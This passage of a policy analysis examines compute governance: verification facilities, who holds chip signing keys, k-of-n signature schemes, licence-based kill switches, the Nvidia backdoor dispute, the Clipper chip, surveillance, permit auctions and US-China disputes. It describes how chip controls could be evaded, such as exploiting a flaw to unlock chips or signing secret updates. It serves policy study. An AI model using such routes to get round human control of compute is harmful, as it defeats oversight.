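IFP wants the government to develop verification tools before anyone agrees on how to use them. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would set up shared test facilities for companies, agencies and non-profits, run prize competitions funded by philanthropists, and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation would fund further research.

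IFP would give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its work, seven times what the Congressional Budget Office expects the government to spend on the Chip Security Act over six years. IFP considers the investment worthwhile even if the feared risks don't appear. That makes it an easier request than a cap on compute, because a government could pay for the option to slow AI down before deciding whether to use it.

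Shared facilities would also let researchers run tests that have so far been done only on paper or on a single machine. They could wipe a full rack of AI chips, run Cankaya's network gateway under real traffic and invite skilled teams to try to smuggle data past it. With a whole data centre, they could see what happens when thousands of chips fail, restart and receive software updates every week, and check whether MIRI's estimate of less than 1% for the extra parts is realistic.

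China's role in this is less clear. IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, but it also recommends stricter chip controls to extend the American lead. The two aims are compatible if the lead gives Washington something to trade. A data centre that only Americans had tested would do little to convince Beijing, so Chinese engineers would need a chance to attack it too.

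## Who would control the hardware and the permits?

Even if American and Chinese engineers both tested a verifiable data centre by attacking it and found no flaws, someone would still hold its keys. Whoever signs a chip's licences controls that chip, so *Resourced Authority* treats custody of the signing key as a basic assumption about trust rather than a technical detail. Permits raise a similar problem because someone has to set the cap, rate the risks and spend the auction revenue.

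### Four powers over a chip

Controlling a chip involves several different powers, which don't have to belong to the same organisation.

If the manufacturer creates a chip's private key and keeps a copy, it can forge the chip's reports. A chip that generates its own key internally avoids that danger, but the manufacturer still has to vouch for the matching public key, so it could vouch for a chip that doesn't exist. Petrie accepts that outsiders could trust his off-switch only after a detailed investigation of how the manufacturer designs the chips, builds them and loads the keys.

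The power to sign firmware updates is probably the strongest, because whoever holds it can change what the chip measures, whose licences it accepts and what it reports. Petrie and Aarne point out that an update could even change how the chip accepts later updates, so a party that controlled a single update might keep control permanently.

Letting others read the reports is also risky. A rival government with a full list of chip locations and running hours would know how much computing a country can do and where to aim its missiles in a war.

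The power to shut down chips worries buyers most. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Heim's observation that a remote off-switch could deter even close allies from using the chips.

| Who holds the power | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Already writes the firmware and certifies the keys | It would police its own customers, and its home government could give it secret orders |
| One government | Has legal authority and can act fast | It could use the chips against foreigners or critics |
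| Certified third party | Has no chips to sell | Whoever certifies or funds it can put pressure on it |
| Several parties who must all approve | No single party can abuse it | Any one of them can block a decision, including an urgent repair |

It makes sense to split the powers. Nobody should have a copy of a chip's private key. A mistake in reading the reports does limited damage, so a third party could read them, as CSET proposes for location checks. A mistaken rule change or shutdown does more damage, so those decisions need more than one signature.

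*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would instead have an international body authorise firmware updates and make sure none of them weakens enforcement. This would not settle who controls the updates, since the members would still have to agree on how the body votes.

### How several parties sign

Suppose the United States, China, India, Japan and the Netherlands each hold a signing key, and every chip stores the five matching public keys. A rule change would work like this:

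1. The parties' engineers inspect the new software.
2. Each party that approves signs the software's hash with its private key.
3. The chip's owner loads the software and the signatures.
4. The chip counts the valid signatures and installs the software if there are enough.

If a change needs signatures from k of n parties, any k parties can make it and any n − k + 1 can block it.

| Signatures needed out of five | Parties who can change the rules | Parties who can block a change |
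|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The number of signatures required to change the rules also affects the risks from theft and accidents. If three are required, a spy who steals three keys can rewrite the rules, and a fire that destroys three keys can leave no one able to change them.

If any three of the five countries could change the rules, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could rewrite them for Chinese chips without China's consent. China would presumably insist on a different formula, such as requiring approval from the United States, China and any one of the other three. India, Japan and the Netherlands would then have some influence, but none of them could block a change alone.

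Aarne and Petrie see this kind of signing as a way to give weaker states a lasting say over AI, because a powerful state couldn't rewrite the rules if it changed its mind. They admit that a powerful state could still leave slowly by building chips without the devices. They would also like some rules to limit what future rules can allow, for example by permanently banning certain abuses, but they aren't sure this is technically feasible.

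*The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends recording every licence, check and enforcement action in a log that nobody can secretly alter. This would help, but a government could still sign a secret update and keep it out of the log. According to Petrie and Aarne, it is hard to prove that a party didn't sign an update, though trivial to prove that it did. Chips could guard against secret updates by refusing any update that isn't in the log.

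The same paper suggests sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless the parties renew them. The parties would have to decide beforehand what the chips do when a rule expires. If the chips run freely, a state that dislikes the rule only has to wait for it to expire, but if they stop, that state can threaten to shut them all down by refusing to renew the rule.

### Either may halt, or both must agree

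Imagine that every AI chip needs a new licence each week, and that only the United States and China can issue one.

If a chip needs both licences, either government can stop it by refusing. If one licence is enough, the chip stops only when both refuse. Suppose each government has a 5% chance in any year of stopping chips for a bad reason, such as a mistake or an unrelated quarrel, and that the two act independently. The chance of a wrongful shutdown is:

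both licences needed: 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

one licence enough: 0.05² = 0.25%

Requiring both licences makes a wrongful shutdown 39 times as likely, but only this version works against a government that breaks the agreement. If one licence were enough and China were secretly training a forbidden model, it would keep licensing its own chips, and an American refusal would not stop the training.

Aarne and Petrie describe the safer version, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. It would suit a scheme aimed at terrorists or smugglers, whom no major government wants to protect. Plan A's chips, by contrast, would eventually have software that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time, according to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some text to the scenario. If that software isn't ready, the plan would use cruder kill switches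 until it is.

If updates are optional, chips keep running under the old rules when one party refuses to sign a change. But Petrie and colleagues suggest making chips install an update every three months or so, to fix security flaws. If each update needed every party's signature, any party could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Designers could avoid this by requiring fewer signatures to renew the existing rules than to change them.

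A veto could do even more harm if one state found a flaw that unlocked its chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that the state could exploit the flaw and then refuse to sign the repair, leaving every other state bound by the rules. They think this possibility might make an agreement unacceptable to important states. Partly for this reason, they expect a treaty to be more stable if the devices only verify compliance. If one side cheats, the other can then abandon the limits the same day, whereas if the devices enforced the rules, it would first have to work out how to unlock its own chips.

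Devices that only verify would also give governments less power over owners. An owner knows what each check will reveal and can refuse to answer. This protects the owner less if refusing means losing its next shipment of chips, but even then nobody can switch off the chips it already has.

### The backdoor dispute

China has already accused an American company of building this kind of control into its chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of "backdoors" (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either.

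Nvidia denied it, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any. He argued that a backdoor built for one government is a flaw that hackers and hostile states will eventually find. He rejected the comparison with phone features that let owners locate or wipe their devices remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them.

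That distinction is useful, but Nvidia has since blurred it by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Locating a chip is still very different from stopping it, but a Chinese buyer might reasonably worry that Washington could order Nvidia to add a stop function in a later update. A promise from Nvidia can't settle that worry. Chinese engineers would need to inspect the design and firmware, and the chips would have to refuse updates that only Americans had signed.

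Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. It would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies so that neither could unlock a call alone.

Clipper therefore required both agencies to approve. This didn't reassure critics, because both agencies belonged to the same government, and foreign buyers had even less reason to trust it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze also found a flaw. The chip sent a data field that the police needed to find the key, but protected it with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until a fake one passed, which took less than an hour on average, and then use strong encryption that the police couldn't unlock. Few people outside the government bought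 the phones, and the scheme ended within a few years.

The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let owners escape the control, which is what the designers of compute licences should fear most. It didn't let criminals listen to other people's calls, so it doesn't support the usual claim by opponents of chip controls that Clipper proves official access makes everyone less safe. Clipper is weak evidence against location checks or signed meters, since neither needs a stored copy of anyone's key, but better evidence against a kill switch that one government controls and others have to accept on trust.

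### Would Plan A create a surveillance state?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, makes the harshest criticism of Plan A. It argues that network taps would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. In the scenario, nearly all business, engineering and politics depend on AI, so governments could gain access to nearly all of that activity.

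The scenario includes "zero data retention", under which an AI company doesn't store its customers' conversations. According to the critique, this would cover very little of the computing. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run consumer services with full zero retention, and up to 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version. Another 100 billion would have no such protection. If the world used all three allowances, about 99.9% of this computing would be unprotected. The critic also objects that the plan includes an elaborate threat to keep governments in the deal, but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy.

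Alexander replies that Plan A mostly involves ordinary regulation. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections. He compares this to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require the same of factories and pharmacies, yet a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14. He also points out that, under conditions the United States set on chip sales in January 2026, chipmakers must already check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers. He says he heard none of Plan A's critics object to this.

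He does concede several costs:

- Chip companies would go from about average to around the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. Alexander's own guess was the 75th, but he consulted a chip expert who gave the higher figure.
- Governments might have to tax ordinary computers and phones for a while if production surged.
- After 2030, large companies could no longer train new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run privately. He calls this a genuine cost to freedom.
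- A less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open models and drop the requirement to publish research, which is supposed to keep power spread out.

The reply is convincing about factories and laptops but much less so about conversations. American pharmacies record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can search, so the comparison includes the kind of monitoring that critics fear. The comparison also doesn't address foreign control, since no foreign government can shut down an American Xanax factory.

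Better engineering can answer part of the objection. The verifier in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* receives only hashes, so the Chinese government would see very little of what Americans ask their AI systems. But the operator would have to keep readable records, which conflicts with policies of retaining no user data, and the US government could order an American operator to hand them over. Hashes therefore protect users much better from the foreign government than from their own. Requiring operators to delete the records after a short period for checks would reduce this danger.

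One of the scenario's authors replied to the critique that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI. He also said that Plan A would still work without the ban on open models and with far more computing under zero retention. If so, governments could give up the parts that threaten privacy most and keep the rest. Another commenter doubted that they would. He argued that two governments able to agree on Plan A could just as easily agree on a version without the privacy rules, and that the people who would lose from that wouldn't take part in the negotiations.

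### Who would set the cap and rate the risks?

Christoph leaves the cap to "a regulator", but doesn't say who would appoint the regulator or who could overrule it. In Plan A, the two superpowers would decide together. They would raise the ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount, according to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten summary.

A legislature could write a schedule of caps into law, which would be predictable but slow to correct. An agency could respond faster, but companies would lobby it for a looser cap. The EU's carbon market falls in between. The law sets the cap, and a reserve absorbs surplus permits according to a fixed formula. A formula for compute could follow measured gains in efficiency, and officials would then have to explain publicly any departure from it.

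The evaluations behind Christoph's risk multipliers are meant to be independent, but their independence depends partly on who pays for them. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, a strict evaluator will lose business to a lenient one, as happened with the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before 2008. The regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators at random and paying them from permit revenue.

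The regulator would also have to decide who may bid. Allowing only developers to bid would keep speculators out. Opening the auction to everyone would let opponents of AI buy permits and leave them unused, as environmental groups did with US sulphur dioxide permits. At the $7 million price in the auction example, a charity with $70 million could remove a tenth of the year's compute. Some people would call open bidding democratic, but it would also let a rich donor, or a rival country acting through one, tighten a cap that voters had approved.

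### Who would get the money?

Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors, testing facilities and safety research in countries that lack them. Much of the world has to accept the prices and terms set by a few countries that supply chips and cloud computing. He also suggests that groups of countries recognise each other's audits, so a developer wouldn't have to pass the same inspection many times.

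Plan A would return most of the money to the public as a citizen's dividend, but published accounts of the scenario disagree about the amount. Alexander gives $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* gives $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

The opening figures are arithmetically possible. The scenario's $16 trillion from robot permits comes to about $59,000 for each of roughly 270 million American adults, before counting any compute permits. The later figures are harder to reproduce. Alexander says the dividend follows compute production. If production grew at the scenario's limit of fourfold a year, a $25,000 dividend would become $400,000 after two years, a quarter of his figure. He adjusts for extreme deflation, which may explain some of the difference. All these figures illustrate an imagined economy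 and are unsuitable for budget planning.

The proposals differ greatly in how they would treat foreigners. According to Benzinga, the American government in Plan A would start by sending about $1,200 a year to each of four billion adults abroad, excluding China. The total would be $4.8 trillion a year, but each recipient would get less than 3% of what each American would get, and by 2035 only 1%. Under Christoph's proposal, poorer countries would get less money but would gain their own inspectors and laboratories, which would give them some ability to judge whether the rules were working.

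What permit revenue can fund depends as much on the size of the market as on anyone's generosity. The honest bids in the auction example raised $700 million, enough to pay 3,500 investigators $200,000 each for a year or give each American adult $2.59. A permit scheme for training runs can finance good enforcement, but a sizeable dividend would require something like Plan A's boom. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that data-centre permits alone could pay for a larger welfare state, even under Plan A.

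Alex Bores, a New York politician, proposed an "AI dividend" while running for Congress in 2026. It would fund direct payments, worker training, and the government's capacity to oversee AI, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

A large dividend would also give voters a financial stake in the cap. Rodriguez and Cox say that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37, so nearly everyone else would depend on permit income. If a looser cap raised more money, voters would have a strong reason to demand one, even when it was dangerous. Putting the revenue into a fund that paid out a steady amount would make next year's income depend less on this year's cap.

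### Would permits protect the giants?

*AI Cap-and-Trade* starts from the complaint that compute costs have already sidelined academics and small companies. At the prices used earlier, permits would raise the cost of a training run by 50%.

An auction at least charges a newcomer the same price per permit as an established company. The damage would depend on where the exemption for small runs ended. University groups would stay under the limit, and the largest companies could afford to pay. Mid-sized companies that can barely afford a large run today would probably lose out.

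Permits would do little to change who can carry out the largest training runs, because hardly anyone can compete at that scale anyway. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would require an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which no start-up or academic group could raise.

A cap could spread compute more evenly if its designers made that a goal. The AI Futures Project expects that under Plan A about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader by 2035. The leader would then have at most 31% of the group's total. That distribution depends on governments sharing compute with smaller countries and forcing companies to publish their research, and a permit auction would do neither by itself.

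Hardware rules could also protect an incumbent chipmaker. If only its devices satisfied the regulator, every developer would have to buy from it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* therefore calls for open standards that any manufacturer can meet.

### Could officials punish a company they disliked?

Governments can already pressure individual AI companies without a permit system. According to Alexander, the United States temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards. The ban may have been justified, but when a government uses informal powers like these, outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from a political one.

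In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that simple compute rules are harder to abuse than judgements about risk. If every company must use 70% of its compute to serve customers, an auditor can check the share, and an official who ignores a violation leaves evidence. Enforcing a limit on a company's estimated risk depends instead on an assessor's opinion, and nobody can prove that the opinion was biased. The group still considers risk limits the best system if competent people run it, because they reward companies for safer methods and not just for slowing down.

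Companies have their own reasons to prefer uniform rules. Windfall Trust reports that Anthropic has said it would support a slowdown that applied equally to all firms if AI displaced workers faster than the economy could adjust.

Uniform compute rules make favouritism easier to see, but a government could still use them to punish a particular company, contrary to what the AI Futures Project says. The 70% rule would barely affect a company with millions of customers, but a research company with no product would have to leave most of its chips idle. Officials could also set an exemption just above a favoured company's usage, or send auditors to one company every month and to another every three years.

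This is a problem for Christoph's risk multiplier, which makes the amount a developer pays depend on an assessor's opinion. In the auction example, a multiplier of 0.8 instead of 1.5 saved a developer $49 million on a run of 10^26 FLOP. That saving rewards the developer for being careful, but an official who influenced the rating could cost a company the same amount. Narrowing the range to between 0.9 and 1.1 would reduce both the official's leverage and the safety incentive to $14 million.

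Better procedures can reduce the abuse without reducing the incentive. The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company. Suppose two honest assessors choose 0.8 and a biased one chooses 1.5. If all three count equally, the average is 1.03 and the company pays about $16 million too much. The median would still be 0.8, so a regulator worried about corruption should prefer it. Assessors could also choose from a few published bands and explain their choices, subject to appeal. These procedures don't help if the government appoints all the assessors.

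Multipliers therefore seem reasonable in a country with independent courts and several credible evaluators. Elsewhere, a flat permit price with separate safety requirements would be safer, even though it rewards careful developers less.

### When governments disagree

The hardest disputes would be between governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says Plan A has detailed mechanisms for monitoring and destroying compute, but no procedure for deciding what to allow.

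The critic uses an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban, because nobody could test such a model once and trust the result. Chinese regulators disagree. The presidents argue and threaten each other on the phone, and China gives in on condition that the ban applies to both countries. More generally, a practice in the scenario would disappear if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe.

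The critic replies that countries sign agreements to avoid settling everything this way. Few governments would give a rival an off-switch for much of their economy without knowing what happens before anyone uses it. Giving other countries a vote might break ties, but neither superpower would like letting them decide. Alexander describes the other members of the agreement as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which suggests they wouldn't get a vote.

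The scenario's author answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thought open research and mutual threats would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to improvise in each case.

The critic wasn't persuaded, and the strongest part of the rejoinder is its objection to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can too, whereas evidence of dangerous AI research would probably come from experts who disagreed with one another. A government might also destroy the other side's compute for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy relied less on AI and would recover faster.

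Belfield's 2024 paper offers some of the missing structure. He proposes four institutions:

- National regulators would approve the largest training runs and inspect data centres.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor compliance. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also share the benefits of the technology.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that met the agency's standards import advanced chips.
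- The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies.

The agency would grow slowly out of regular summits and cooperation between national AI safety institutes. Belfield notes that the first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the IAEA. His agency would monitor companies and data centres directly. He contrasts it with Trager and colleagues' proposal for an international body that would certify whole countries and leave them to supervise their own companies.

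These institutions would handle ordinary disputes well, such as whether a data centre in Brazil had passed its inspection, but would struggle with a dispute between the United States and China. Losing access to imported chips is a serious penalty for most countries, but the United States controls much of the supply and China is building its own. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project. The nuclear precedent has the same weakness, because the IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Even the World Trade Organization, which the critic cites as an example of proper procedure, has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocked new judges from being appointed.

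No court can force a superpower to obey, but the two governments could agree on whether companies may use a new method while its status is in dispute. If companies may use it until both governments ban it, the Chinese company in the example continues its research, and the United States has to make threats to stop it. If both governments must approve the method first, the research waits until China persuades the United States. Plan A's verification methods are already closer to the second rule, because they check that data centres run only approved programs and models. Whoever wrote the procedure for approving new models would therefore decide most of these disputes in advance.
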